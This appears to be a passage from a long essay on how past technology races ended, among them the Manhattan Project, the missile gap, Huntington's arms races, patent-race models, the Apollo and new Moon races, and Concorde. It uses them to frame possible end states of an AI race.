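# How technology races ended, and what end states an AI race could reach

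## What a technology race is and the ways one can end

A technology race is a contest in which two or more parties each speed up work on a technology because they believe a rival may develop it first. States have raced for battleships, nuclear weapons and space rockets, and firms have raced for patents. Governments now describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race too, and they often use three terms. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

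In *Arms Races* (1958), the political scientist Samuel Huntington defined an arms race as a competitive peacetime build-up by two states or coalitions that stems from conflicting purposes or mutual fear. The United States Navy grew quickly in the 1880s and 1890s, but by this definition it was not in a race, because it apparently was not responding to another power's build-up. A technology race likewise requires each side's pace to depend on what it thinks the other is doing.

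### Events, markets and positions

Some races have a finish line, an event agreed or declared in advance that lets everyone see who came first. Landing people on the Moon is the standard example. In a race for a market, firms compete for customers over decades with no finish line, several can do well at once, and the early leader often ends up as one large company among others. Patents make a commercial race more like a race with a finish line, because the law gives a large reward to whoever makes the discovery first.

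A contest for relative position has no fixed endpoint. Each side wants a certain ratio of its own strength to its rival's, and still wants it when the weapons change. Britain and France competed in sailing ships, then steam warships, then ironclads, and Huntington observed that the ratios each side wanted stayed roughly the same throughout. Such a contest stops when one side accepts the ratio on offer, or when something else stops it.

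The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that people who talk of an AI race usually have the wrong sort of race in mind. Thomas Edison may have won the electricity race and become rich, but this did not change the balance of power between countries, and every developed country now has electricity. The same is true of cars and computers. Alexander makes an exception for nuclear weapons because a country either has them or does not, and there is no slightly worse atomic bomb that destroys half a city. By contrast, when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were somewhat worse and easier to see.

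Alexander compares AI to bombers, because a country two years behind would still have AI, only weaker. The exception is a "hard takeoff", in which a system passes some threshold and then improves its own intelligence so fast that even a six-month lead is decisive. Alexander doubts this will happen while computing power is the limiting resource, and also argues that people are inconsistent about the need to win. If they think AI is an ordinary technology, they have little reason to insist on winning, and if they expect a takeoff, they have good reason to worry about whether the winner could control the result.

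The distinction is useful for judging how much finishing first is worth at the time, but of little use for judging how long the advantage lasts. The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and Huntington put the gap for the hydrogen bomb at only ten months. Alexander concedes that having a slightly worse weapon can also matter a good deal if a war comes at the wrong moment.

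### Two races against a rival who was hardly running

Because a race depends on what governments believe, a government can race against a rival that isn't competing. American history has two well-documented examples.

The first is the wartime atomic bomb. Émigré physicists, among them Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, feared a German weapon. The Nuclear Museum notes that they had grounds to, because German scientists had split uranium in 1938 and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation on American atomic intelligence, American officials came to believe that the German project was well ahead of their own.

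Germany was not racing to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) puts the entire wartime budget of the German nuclear programme at about 10 million marks. The V-2 rocket cost 2 billion marks. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, cost 2 billion dollars, which was about as heavy a burden on the American economy as the V-2 was on the German one. In December 1941, with the Russian campaign going badly, the German authorities ordered a stop to research that would not produce results in time to be used in the war, and the army handed the uranium work back to a civilian research council. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, was convinced that pursuing a bomb was futile, and he backed the rocket instead.

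Historians still argue about the German scientists. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, holds that they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists never worked out how a bomb would function, and that a German bomb programme did not fail, because it "was never started". Both sides agree that the German state never mounted the industrial effort a bomb required. The early fear of a German bomb was still reasonable. Popp and colleagues think a few plutonium bombs might have been possible had Germany begun an aggressive project by about mid-1940, and the two countries' reactor experiments were roughly level until the middle of 1942.

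The Americans learned in November 1944 that Germany had dropped out of the race. The Alsos Mission, a unit sent to find out how far the Germans had got, captured documents in Strasbourg that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, later called "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* reproduces the passage. The Americans continued their work anyway and carried out their first test eight months after capturing the documents.

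The second case is the "missile gap", the belief that the Soviet Union was about to have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) contains a frank talking paper that agency official Howard Stoertz wrote in 1968. In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, American intelligence judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs sometime between mid-1960 and mid-1961. By February 1960, the forecast for mid-1961 had fallen to 140 to 200 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961), an estimate the State Department later published, put the figure at 10 to 25, and later revisions lowered it further.

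Stoertz explains how analysts made the error. They knew a lot about Soviet missile tests but almost nothing about production or deployment, because they could not watch most of the country. They decided that failing to find missile sites did not mean there were none. They would have preferred to give no numbers, but defence planners needed some, so the analysts projected the steady build-up that a capable rival who valued ICBMs highly should want. But the Soviet leaders had apparently decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and to press on with a better model. Even after the correction, the US Air Force dissented, putting the mid-1961 force at about 50 launchers.

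The Soviet Union, unlike Germany, was racing, but the Americans had misjudged its pace and its choice of weapon. According to the 1961 estimate, it had 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe, and would have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963. Strictly, the German case fails the definition of a race after 1942, since only one side was speeding up, and the missile gap meets it only loosely. Both are better called mistaken races. A country in a mistaken race has the same fears, budget and deadlines as it would in a real one, so it needs good information about its rival to tell the difference.

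### Huntington's arms races

Huntington listed thirteen arms races between 1840 and the time he wrote, and named three ways for one to end: war, an agreement to stop, or victory for a side that gets the balance it wants and holds it until the rival gives up. In a 1987 reprint, editors from the Federation of American Scientists added their own verdict on each race. The table sorts the races by that verdict and gives averages calculated from Huntington's dates.

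| How it ended | Races | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| War | France and Germany, land, 1911–14; France and Germany, land, 1934–39; Soviet Union and Germany, land, 1934–41; Germany and England, air, 1934–39; United States and Japan, naval, 1934–41 | 5 years |
| Arms agreement | Argentina and Chile, naval, 1890–1902; England and United States, naval, 1916–30; Japan and United States, naval, 1916–22 | 11 years |
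| Petered out | France and England, naval, 1840–66; France and Germany, land, 1874–94; England against France and Russia, naval, 1884–1904; England and Germany, naval, 1898–1912 | 20 years |
| Still running in 1987 | Soviet Union and United States, nuclear, from 1946 | n/a |

Huntington thought that long races were less likely to end in war because the danger points come early. The first comes when one state starts to build and the other must respond. The responding state may decide to attack while it is still ahead. The second comes if that state does nothing at first and then tries frantically to recover, because the challenger may prefer to fight before losing its gains. If war doesn't break out at either point, each side comes to expect the other's regular increases, and over time the two either reach an accommodation or one of them accepts second place.

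Huntington thought a qualitative race, in which the sides replace old weapons with new ones, was much safer than a quantitative race, in which they build up more of the same weapon. This was partly because a qualitative race need not cost more, whereas a quantitative race takes an ever larger share of national income and needs an aroused public to pay for it. British naval spending, for example, fell from about £12.8 million in 1859 to under £11 million in 1867, while ironclads were replacing wooden ships. He also thought qualitative races tend towards equality, because scientists working separately on the same problem tend to reach the same answer at about the same time. A quantitative lead is rarely lost, but Huntington wrote of qualitative superiority that "once achieved it is always lost."

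The averages are weak evidence. A war cuts a race short, so races that end in war will look short whatever caused the war. Four of the five also ended in the same war, which leaves only two independent cases. Jeremy Stone, the federation's director, also objected in the 1987 reprint that even if the chance of war is low in any one year, decades of racing give an accident or a crisis many more chances to start one. These criticisms weaken the averages more than they weaken Huntington's account of the two danger points.

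### When a follower gives up

Economists have asked the narrower question of when the follower in a race gives up. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, found that this depends on whether the follower can still overtake the leader. A decent chance of winning by luck is not enough. If the leader can guarantee that it stays ahead, and the prize is too small to cover the cost of two full research programmes, the follower should quit at once, even when the lead is tiny.

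In one of their models, two firms move step by step towards a patent. In each period a firm can stand still at no cost, walk one step, or sprint two steps at more than twice the cost of walking. Each firm knows how far the other had got by the end of the last period, but not what it is doing now. If both arrive in the same period, the one that has gone further wins, and if they are level, each has an even chance.

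Suppose the patent is worth 100, a walk of one step costs 8 and a sprint of two steps costs 20. The leader has three steps left and the follower has five. If the follower sprints while the leader walks, the follower spends 20 and is still one step behind. From there, the leader would sprint often enough to reduce the follower's expected further profit to zero. The follower therefore can't expect to recover the 20, and quits at the start. The leader slows to a walk, spends 24 over three periods and makes a profit of 76.

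If the two firms are instead level with three steps left, both sprint for two periods and spend 40 each for an even chance at the prize of 100. Each firm's expected profit is 10. Together they spend 80, most of the prize's value, on duplicated effort.

The outcome is uncertain when the leader is one step ahead. Suppose the leader needs one step and the follower two. If the follower sprints, it ties if the leader walks and wastes 20 if the leader sprints. Neither firm can let the other predict its move, so both vary what they do. With these numbers, the leader sprints 60% of the time and the follower gives up 76% of the time.

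A race continues as long as the firm that is behind could still leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may come in stages, so that a lucky breakthrough in the first stage puts the laggard in front, or firms may be unable to see each other's current work, so that one can catch up unobserved. As the delay in observing a rival shrinks towards zero, so does the lead needed to drive that rival out.

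The French challenge to the British navy fits both accounts fairly well. France was badly outnumbered in sailing ships, so it tried to leapfrog Britain by building ironclads. It launched its first in November 1859, a year before Britain, and by May 1861 it had fifteen built or under construction to Britain's seven. But Britain had more industry, and by 1866 it had nineteen ironclads to France's thirteen. France stopped contesting the old ratio of three to two. In Huntington's qualitative races, new weapons often restart the competition in this way, which helps explain why the races last so long.

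The model applies to governments only with a caveat. A firm that quits loses what it has spent and moves on, but a state that quits may have to live alongside the winner. If it fears what the winner will do, it may keep racing long after the race has stopped making financial sense.

### Five end states and a test for them

An end state is the lasting arrangement between rivals once they are no longer speeding up in response to each other. Earlier technology races suggest five end states, each easy to confuse with a similar outcome.

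The first is a crossed finish line, where someone achieves the declared goal, everyone sees it, and the contest over that goal ends. It resembles a lasting monopoly, in which one holder keeps for decades a capability that rivals want and cannot reproduce, except that coming first does not prevent rivals from achieving the same goal later. A monopoly needs something that keeps rivals out, so the four years in which only the United States had the atomic bomb were a lead rather than a monopoly.

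Abandonment means that one or all rivals stop pursuing the technology, or the version of it they raced for. When only one gives up, the result can look like monopoly because a single party has the technology. The difference is that a rival that abandons the technology no longer thinks it is worth pursuing, while a rival shut out by a monopoly still wants it but cannot get it.

In a joint project, rivals build or run the technology together and share the results. Parity means that each rival has enough of the technology that being somewhat ahead no longer changes what either can force on the other. Both may come with treaties, inspectors and regular meetings, which makes them easy to confuse, but at parity each side still owns its own technology and could use it against the other. Parity does not require equal numbers. It differs from a close race, in which a small lead still matters and both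 sides therefore keep racing. An agreed limit is a cap on building or using a technology that rivals accept and can check. It may help to maintain parity or may make an abandonment binding.

Real cases do not always fit these categories neatly. In the 1860s, France gave up its claim to match Britain's ironclads but kept its own, which falls short of abandonment. War ended more of Huntington's races than anything else did, but it is not one of the five categories because it stops a race without settling what arrangement follows.

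None of these works gives a way to judge whether a proposed ending makes sense as a goal, so the following chapters use a coherence test made for that purpose. The test has three questions: could we recognise the end state if we reached it, would it last, and could it be reached by means its supporters accept?

Each question has caused trouble for governments before. For almost four years, American officials could not tell whether they were behind in missiles, so they could not have used a plan to stop once they were safely ahead. The naval balance that the great powers agreed at Washington in 1922 was easy to observe, and it held until 1934, when a new leadership in Japan decided to stop accepting the smaller share. People are most inclined to skip the third question. After 1945, a small but articulate group of Americans reasoned that keeping the atomic bomb to themselves meant attacking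 the Soviet Union before it could build one, and they urged such an attack.

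## Crossing a finish line: the race to the Moon

The United States won the race to the Moon on 20 July 1969, when Neil Armstrong and Buzz Aldrin landed in the Sea of Tranquility. Few technology races have ended so clearly, and the White House invoked this one in its AI plan of July 2025. The Americans had chosen the finish line themselves. In the spring of 1961 President John F. Kennedy looked for a contest in space that the United States could win, and his advisers told him a crewed landing was the best candidate.

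### Choosing the finish line

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in 1957 and, on 12 April 1961, put the first person, Yuri Gagarin, into orbit. Eight days later, Kennedy sent his vice-president, Lyndon Johnson, a list of questions in the *Memorandum for Vice President* (1961). He asked whether the country had a chance of beating the Soviets by putting a laboratory in space, making a trip around the Moon, landing a rocket on the Moon, or sending a man there and back by rocket. If not, he wanted to know whether there was some other programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win". He also asked what it would cost and whether people were working on it 24 hours a day, but not what the United States would do on the Moon.

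Hugh Dryden, NASA's deputy administrator, went through the list in *Discussion Notes by the Deputy Administrator*. He saw "no chance" of beating the Soviets to a laboratory for several people, because their flights had already shown that they could launch one. He saw "a chance" of beating them to a crewed landing if the United States made a determined effort, and he thought a first attempt might be possible in 1967. The Soviets led in orbital flight because they had probably started work on it in about 1954, but Dryden doubted that they had a great head start on a landing.

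Wernher von Braun, who had led the development of the V-2 for Germany and now built rockets for NASA, was more confident. In his letter to Johnson, *Wernher von Braun to the Vice President of the United States* (1961), he wrote that the best Soviet rocket could put 14,000 pounds into orbit. An American one-man capsule weighed 3,900 pounds, so the Soviets could launch several people at once whenever they liked. He estimated that the same rocket could set down about 1,400 pounds gently on the Moon, enough for a radio transmitter but not for the rocket needed to bring a man home. Landing a man and returning him would take a rocket about ten times as powerful, which he thought it unlikely that either country had.

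| Goal | Dryden | Von Braun |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed laboratory in orbit | "No chance" | Not a good chance: the Soviets could do it in 1961, the Americans in 1964 |
| Instruments landed softly on the Moon | The Soviets could do it already | A "sporting chance", in early 1962 |
| Crew around the Moon | A chance, by 1966 | A "sporting chance" in 1965–66, though the Soviets could send one man in 1962 or 1963 if they cut safety |
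| Crew landed and brought home | "A chance", in 1967 | An "excellent chance", in 1967–68 |

The landing was attractive because it was the hardest goal on the list. In the patent-race models, a follower should give up once the leader can guarantee to stay ahead, and the Soviets were close to that position in Earth orbit. A landing required both countries to build a new rocket, so most of the Soviet lead no longer mattered. *An Assessment of the Decision*, a NASA history text, makes the same point and quotes the political scientist John Logsdon, who has written two books on the decision. Logsdon argues that the United States "effectively undercut Soviet space spectaculars" simply by announcing the goal. The Soviets went on collecting firsts, including the first spacewalk in March 1965, but the world now had a bigger event to wait for.

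Kennedy could have picked something in which the United States already led. Dryden pointed out that the country was ahead in communications and weather satellites, which would directly benefit people all over the world, but he conceded that they were "not as dramatic as manned flight". The goal of a race has to attract public attention, and with better storm warnings there is no single moment when someone wins.

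NASA's existing ten-year plan already included a landing between 1970 and 1975. The agency first estimated the plan's cost at $17.9 billion and later, with proper back-ups, at $22.3 billion. Aiming for 1967 raised the total to $33.7 billion, which Dryden attributed largely to paying for the work over a shorter time. Von Braun warned that the opponent was a country "whose peacetime economy is on a wartime footing", and that the United States would not win without measures it had so far accepted only in national emergencies.

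On 25 May 1961, Kennedy asked Congress to support landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. According to *John F. Kennedy's Space Legacy and Its Lessons for Today*, Logsdon's essay in *Issues in Science and Technology*, the president approved an immediate 89% increase in NASA's budget.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union, which von Braun imagined on a wartime footing, had no central space agency. Lindroos's *The Soviet Manned Lunar Program* describes design bureaus, many of them under different ministries, that each designed and built their own hardware and then lobbied the leadership to fly it. Sergei Korolev, who had built the rocket that launched Gagarin, led the most accomplished bureau. His main rival, Vladimir Chelomei, had no experience with space launchers but had hired Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's son, and soon had the largest budget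 of any bureau.

Korolev was working on a giant rocket, the N1, before Kennedy's speech. In September 1962 the government approved a version of it, but only to launch a military space station armed with nuclear weapons. The Communist Party's Central Committee did not resolve to land a cosmonaut on the Moon until 3 August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy had set his goal. It wanted the landing to take place in 1967 or 1968. On the same day it approved Chelomei's separate project to fly two cosmonauts around the Moon. By the end of the year, three bureaus had submitted competing designs for the landing.

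A long-running quarrel between Korolev and Valentin Glushko, the leading Soviet designer of rocket engines, did much to shape the N1. Glushko's testimony in the 1930s had helped send Korolev to a labour camp, and in the early 1960s the two fell out again over fuel. Korolev wanted liquid hydrogen and similar high-energy fuels. Glushko preferred toxic chemicals that could be stored and that ignited on contact, and he refused to build what Korolev wanted. Korolev turned to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau had made only aircraft engines. In the time available, Kuznetsov could produce only a fairly weak rocket engine, so the final N1 needed 30 of them in its first stage. Korolev also rejected a proposal to build a test stand for the rocket. He died during surgery in January 1966, and his successor, Vasili Mishin, had less political influence.

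The engineers therefore never fired the first stage on the ground before they flew it. James Oberg, a space engineer, describes the four launches in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Yes, There Was a Moon Race* (1990). On 21 February 1969 the first N1 flew for about a minute before sensors detected a fire in the tail and shut down the engines. The second exploded on 3 July, thirteen days before Apollo 11 took off, and destroyed its launch pad. The third, in mid-1971, went into a roll that its steering rockets could not stop. The fourth, in November 1972, flew for nearly two minutes before another fire destroyed it.

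Mishin's engineers thought they were close to fixing the N1, and had two improved rockets nearly ready by 1974. But RussianSpaceWeb's *USSR kills its Moon rocket* says that Dmitry Ustinov, the party secretary in charge of the defence industry, called a meeting about the rocket that May and invited neither Mishin nor Kuznetsov. The head of the Academy of Sciences admitted that no scientific project justified the rocket. The government removed Mishin and gave his post to Glushko, who stopped the work after the country had spent an estimated four billion roubles. Workers at the launch site turned pieces of the rockets into sheds, gazebos and playground equipment.

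### Whether the Americans had an opponent

In a talk reported by Seattle Astronomy (2015), Logsdon argued that for the first few years of the Moon race "the United States was racing only itself," because the Soviet Union still had no lunar programme in September 1963.

Logsdon explains in David's *New Secrets of Huge Soviet Moon Rocket Revealed* that American intelligence analysts told the White House in 1961, and for two years afterwards, that the Soviets very likely planned a landing, but that they could see no physical preparations for one on Apollo's schedule. A 1962 intelligence report put the chances that the Soviets were aiming for a landing at "better than even", according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2011), and agents picked up signs of a real competitor only in 1964. The early Moon race is a stranger case than the missile gap, when analysts had overestimated the Soviets, because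 spending rose even though analysts reported that they could not find Soviet preparations.

It went up because the aim was prestige. The Bureau of the Budget, which had reason to look for savings, reviewed the programme in 1963. Logsdon's *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon* quotes its conclusion that the fundamental justification was the "unacceptability" of the Russians being active in space on a large scale while the Americans were not. That reasoning would have applied to any large Soviet space effort, whether or not it was aimed at the Moon.

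Kennedy had doubts about the race. By 1963 some of his advisers wanted to let the end-of-decade deadline slip to save money, and on 20 September he proposed at the United Nations that the two countries go to the Moon together. Logsdon thinks Kennedy may have made the offer partly because he knew the United States was ahead. According to Seattle Astronomy, Khrushchev was interested at first, but his advisers talked him out of it because working together would have revealed how little the Soviet Union had.

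Oberg rejects the idea that the race was one-sided and insists that the Americans were responding to "an authentic Soviet challenge". The evidence for the later years favors him. In 1968 American satellites photographed what looked like an impressive Soviet launch campaign, and NASA sped up. By August it had decided to send Apollo 8, only the second crewed Apollo flight, to the Moon. The photographs actually showed mock-ups, which the Soviets were hauling back and forth to test the plumbing and wiring at the pad. American officials were almost certain that cosmonauts would fly around the Moon in early December, when the Soviets had a launch window. But the Soviets wanted more uncrewed tests first and did not launch a crew.

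The two accounts are compatible because they describe different periods. Until August 1964, only the United States was racing to land on the Moon. From then on, the Soviet government also had a landing date, chosen to beat Apollo, and by 1968 NASA was changing its schedule because of what it thought the Soviets were about to do. This meets the definition of a technology race.

### What the landing settled

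The landing worked as a finish line because everyone could see it and the Soviet leaders had wanted to do it first. On the day Apollo 8 left for the Moon, an aide to Soviet space officials wrote in his diary that the day was "darkened with the realization of lost opportunities". After the Americans landed, the Soviet programme lost most of its purpose, since there was little glory in repeating the landing years later with a smaller crew.

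Even so, the Soviet Union denied after Apollo 11 that it had ever been in the race, saying it had never been interested in such a costly and dangerous venture. Many people in the West believed this, and some had called the race a fraud since 1963. In Oberg's account, the Soviet Union cancelled the N1 partly because a late landing would have exposed its earlier denials. The newspaper Izvestia acknowledged the programme on 18 August 1989. So a government can win a race publicly without its rival admitting defeat, in this case for twenty years.

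The United States began winding down its Moon program before it won the race. NASA's share of federal spending peaked at about 4.4% in 1966, then fell to about 2.3% in the year of the landing and about 1% in 1975, partly because the heaviest development work came early. But in 1970 NASA also cancelled three planned landings, Apollo 18, 19 and 20, and the last crew left the Moon in December 1972. A few years later, a spare Apollo craft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit. According to figures in Issues in Science and Technology, Apollo cost $151 billion in 2010 dollars, compared with $28 billion for the Manhattan Project.

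Logsdon, who mostly admires Apollo, came to call it "a dead-end undertaking" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2012). He told the American Museum of Natural History, in *John F. Kennedy and the Race to the Moon*, that winning had turned NASA into a large engineering organisation built around human space flight, and that the country had since been unwilling to pay for what it could do. The deadline explains much of this. Kennedy had asked for one landing by a certain date, so NASA built what would achieve that soonest, and nobody had decided what to use the rockets for afterwards.

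The win also settled very little in the rest of the rivalry. Sputnik had frightened Americans in 1957 for a sound military reason, because the rocket that launched it was an intercontinental missile. By 1969 the Moon race no longer had that link to missiles. The Saturn V was far too large and slow to prepare to be useful as a weapon, and the N1 was the first Soviet rocket not designed mainly as one. Within about a year of the landing, the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in the number of its intercontinental missiles. It launched the first space station, Salyut 1, in 1971, two years before the first American station, and launched many more satellites than the United States each year through the 1970s.

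The Moon landing ended the race to land, but the two countries kept reacting to each other. When the United States began work on a reusable space shuttle, Soviet leaders came to see it as a military threat and ordered one of their own. Oberg puts the cost of the Soviet project at 14 billion roubles over twelve years, more than three times the estimate for the Moon rocket. By 1990, people in the Soviet Union were publicly asking what it was for.

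### The new Moon race

Half a century later, the United States is racing to the Moon again, this time against China, as NASA's administrator describes in *Comments By NASA Administrator Jared Isaacman On 23 October 2026* (Cowing, 2026). By the time China first put an astronaut in orbit, in 2003, the United States had landed on the Moon six times and flown 113 shuttle missions. Isaacman now expects China to be able to land people on the Moon within three years, and says the race "will be much closer than it ever needed to be". He blames institutional inertia, misplaced priorities and decades of American decisions. This is strong evidence that coming first in 1969 did not secure a lasting lead.

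Smith (2026), in *China Plans "Two Launches, Lunar Orbit Rendezvous" to Land Taikonauts on Moon*, sets out the American and Chinese schedules. The American programme, Artemis, first aimed to land in 2024. Artemis II took four astronauts around the Moon in April 2026. Artemis III, which NASA changed that February to a rehearsal in Earth orbit, will have a crew practise docking with lunar landers. Aerospace America's *NASA eyeing year-end tanking test and summer 2027 launch for Artemis III* (2026) reports that the mission is on track for mid-2027. The landing should follow in 2028. SpaceX and Blue Origin are each building a lander, and NASA will choose between them only when tests make the choice obvious, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* (2026).

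China has said since 2023 that it will land people on the Moon before 2030. It plans to launch the crew and the lander on separate rockets and join them in lunar orbit. Three uncrewed tests come first: the crew capsule in Earth orbit in 2027, the lander on the Moon in 2028, and a full rehearsal in 2029. The Long March-10 rocket for these missions had not yet made its technical test flight when Xinhua's *China steadily advances lunar exploration endeavors* (2026) appeared on 24 November.

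China and the United States are both behind schedule on the robotic missions that should precede their astronauts. China called off the launch of Chang'e-7, a probe bound for the lunar south pole, hours before lift-off in August, and will not try again before 2027. NASA had advertised up to four robotic landers for 2026, but none had flown by late October, according to *Dodging bullets and firing blanks* (Foust, 2026). The explosion of Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket on its pad had grounded one, two had slipped into 2027, and the fourth, Griffin-1, was due at the turn of the year.

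The finish line is less clear than it was in the 1960s. The United States has already landed people on the Moon, so in American terms the contest is about who gets there next. IANS's *US in renewed Moon race with China, timeline now measured in months* (2026) reports that Isaacman told an interviewer in July that the Chinese would certainly land and the only question was whether Americans would return before them. Chinese officials mostly describe a programme meeting its own targets, and the Xinhua report does not mention the United States. As in 1961, one side is announcing the race, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much the race affects the other side's pace. CNN's *This year could mark a space-race tipping point* (2026) notes that Chinese secrecy makes it hard to say for certain who is ahead.

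A first landing by either country would also leave open the competition for sites on the Moon. Both countries want a permanent base near the south pole, where scientists think there is ice that could supply water, air and rocket fuel, and good sites may be scarce. When Chang'e-7 stayed on the ground, Isaacman said that the United States might have "dodged a bullet", because the probe was heading for Shackleton crater and could have kept others away from some of the most interesting spots.

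A base would also need money for decades. Isaacman said at a conference in September that NASA's present freedom to act "is based on China", and that very little of the past year's progress would have happened without that competition. Apollo also drew its support from competition with a rival, and its budget was already falling three years before anyone reached the Moon.

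## Abandonment: supersonic airliners and Japan's Fifth Generation computers

Rivals abandon a technology for different reasons. One country may quit because it has lost, as the Soviet Union did when it scrapped its Moon rocket. All the rivals may quit because the technology turns out not to be worth having, which is roughly what happened with supersonic airliners and with the computers that Japan and its competitors tried to build in the 1980s. Or a government may renounce a technology it considers too dangerous to keep and ask others to do the same, as the United States did with biological weapons in 1969.

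When a country quits a technology race, its reasons can be hard to tell at the time. When the United States gave up on supersonic airliners in 1971, it was well behind Europe and looked like the loser.

### A treaty without an exit

*Concorde* (Owen, 2002) traces the British side through cabinet papers. In March 1959 a committee of aircraft firms and government researchers recommended a supersonic airliner that could carry about 150 passengers across the Atlantic. Ministers first hoped to build it with the United States. But the Americans wanted a steel aircraft that flew at about Mach 3, three times the speed of sound, and the British wanted a light-alloy one that flew at Mach 2, a speed at which the heat from air friction was still manageable. By mid-1961 officials thought an American deal unlikely, and Britain was already talking to France.

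The Treasury opposed the project from the start. The chancellor, Selwyn Lloyd, tried to announce its abandonment in the summer of 1961, more than a year before the agreement to build the aircraft. In November 1962 a cabinet committee admitted that the aircraft could not pass a normal economic test, and that American industry might later replace it with something better. The committee also feared that if Britain stayed out while the Americans, the French and perhaps the Russians went ahead, Britain might be giving up the market for large airliners altogether. Neither the manufacturers nor BOAC, the state airline, would invest their own money. The cabinet approved the project anyway, at an estimated cost of £150–170 million.

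Britain and France signed the Concorde treaty on 29 November 1962. Its seven short articles, reproduced in Heritage Concorde's *1962 Concorde Treaty*, committed them to share the work, the spending and the proceeds of sales equally. In July the draft had covered only feasibility studies, for which the Treasury would allow £50,000. By early November it covered designing an aircraft, and by the end of the month it also covered producing one. The treaty had no break clause, as a minister confirmed to Parliament (Hansard, 1973), and it made no provision for one country to carry on alone, according to a later answer in Hansard.

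By June 1964 Concorde's estimated cost had reached £275 million. The National Archives' *Briefing notes for the Prime Minister Alec Douglas-Home on Concorde* shows that officials told him there had always been doubts about the project's cost and usefulness. A Labour government took office that October and within ten days announced that it wanted to re-examine the project, intending to cancel it. The senior official at the aviation ministry called the government's methods "a text book example of how not to do it". The French refused to stop, and ministers discovered that they were bound by an international treaty and could face heavy penalties for leaving. According to *A Treaty too Far?*, a study of the negotiations, officials argued that cancelling would probably cost more than continuing. In January 1965 the government gave in. *Tony Benn tried to kill Concorde* (Kossoff, 1999) reports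 that in 1968 ministers still privately wanted to drop the aircraft, while publicly praising it as a triumph of cooperation.

Britain could legally withdraw only if it and France agreed that circumstances had fundamentally changed. In early 1974 officials from both countries concluded that they had, because the market for Concorde had virtually disappeared. That July the two governments decided to finish the sixteen aircraft already under way and build no more. Economists advise ignoring sunk costs, meaning money that no decision can recover. That advice was hard to follow here because stopping meant paying compensation, losing jobs and straining relations with France. In 1973 a parliamentary committee had identified the underlying mistake, which was committing to a highly speculative project in a single stage, with no points at which the governments could withdraw.

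### The American and Soviet airliners

On 4 June 1963 Pan American, the leading American international airline, announced that it was taking options on six Concordes. The next day President Kennedy committed the United States to building a better aircraft. According to Time, that passage was not in the advance text of his speech. HistoryNet quotes him as saying privately, "We'll beat that bastard de Gaulle." The head of the Federal Aviation Agency (FAA) had warned that without such an aircraft the country would "lose prestige in the eyes of the world", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. *Supersonic Transport* (2018) reports that the specification called for 300 passengers and a speed of Mach 2.5 to 3, both higher than Concorde's.

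Each programme now hurried because of the other. Owen calls the perceived race a "pacing factor" on both sides of the Atlantic, and some participants later blamed it for hasty decisions. By 1967 sixteen airlines had reserved 74 Concordes, and many had also reserved the American aircraft, mostly because they feared their competitors would fly supersonic first. The reservations only held places in the delivery queue, and Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them "phoney orders".

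Boeing won the American design competition at the end of 1966 with the 2707, whose wings would swing back for high speed. The mechanism proved too heavy, and in 1968 the company started again with a fixed wing. When Congress voted on the project in 1971, Boeing had built a full-size mock-up but had not finished a prototype.

By then the sonic boom had become a political problem. An aircraft flying faster than sound produces shock waves that people on the ground hear as a thunderclap all along its route. In 1964 the FAA had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months to see whether people would put up with them (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). About a quarter of residents told interviewers they could not learn to live with the noise. If airlines could not fly supersonic over land, they would lose many of the routes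 on which the aircraft was supposed to pay for itself.

The other problem was fuel. Concorde weighed 400,000 pounds fully loaded. Half of that was fuel and only 25,000 pounds was payload, so it carried eight pounds of fuel for every pound of passengers and baggage.

President Nixon supported the 2707. Environmental groups opposed it because they worried about noise and effects on the upper atmosphere. Economists as far apart politically as Milton Friedman and John Kenneth Galbraith also opposed it, because they thought a commercially sound airliner would not need public money. In March 1971 the House of Representatives voted 215 to 204 to stop funding it, and the Senate followed by 51 to 46. The House tried to revive the programme in May, but the Senate refused.

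The Soviet Union's supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144, first flew on 31 December 1968, two months before Concorde. In June 1973 one broke up at the Paris Air Show, killing its crew of six and eight people on the ground. The Tu-144 began carrying mail and freight in December 1975 and passengers in November 1977, on a single weekly route between Moscow and Alma-Ata. The Soviet airline Aeroflot withdrew it from passenger service after 55 passenger flights and a fatal test flight of an improved version in May 1978.

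| | Concorde | Tu-144 | Boeing 2707 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First flight | March 1969 | December 1968 | Never flew |
| Aircraft built | 20, of which 16 were production models | 16 | None |
| Passenger service | January 1976 to October 2003 | November 1977 to June 1978 | None |
| Public cost | Over £1,700 million | No reliable figure | About $1 billion |

### What the Americans lost by quitting

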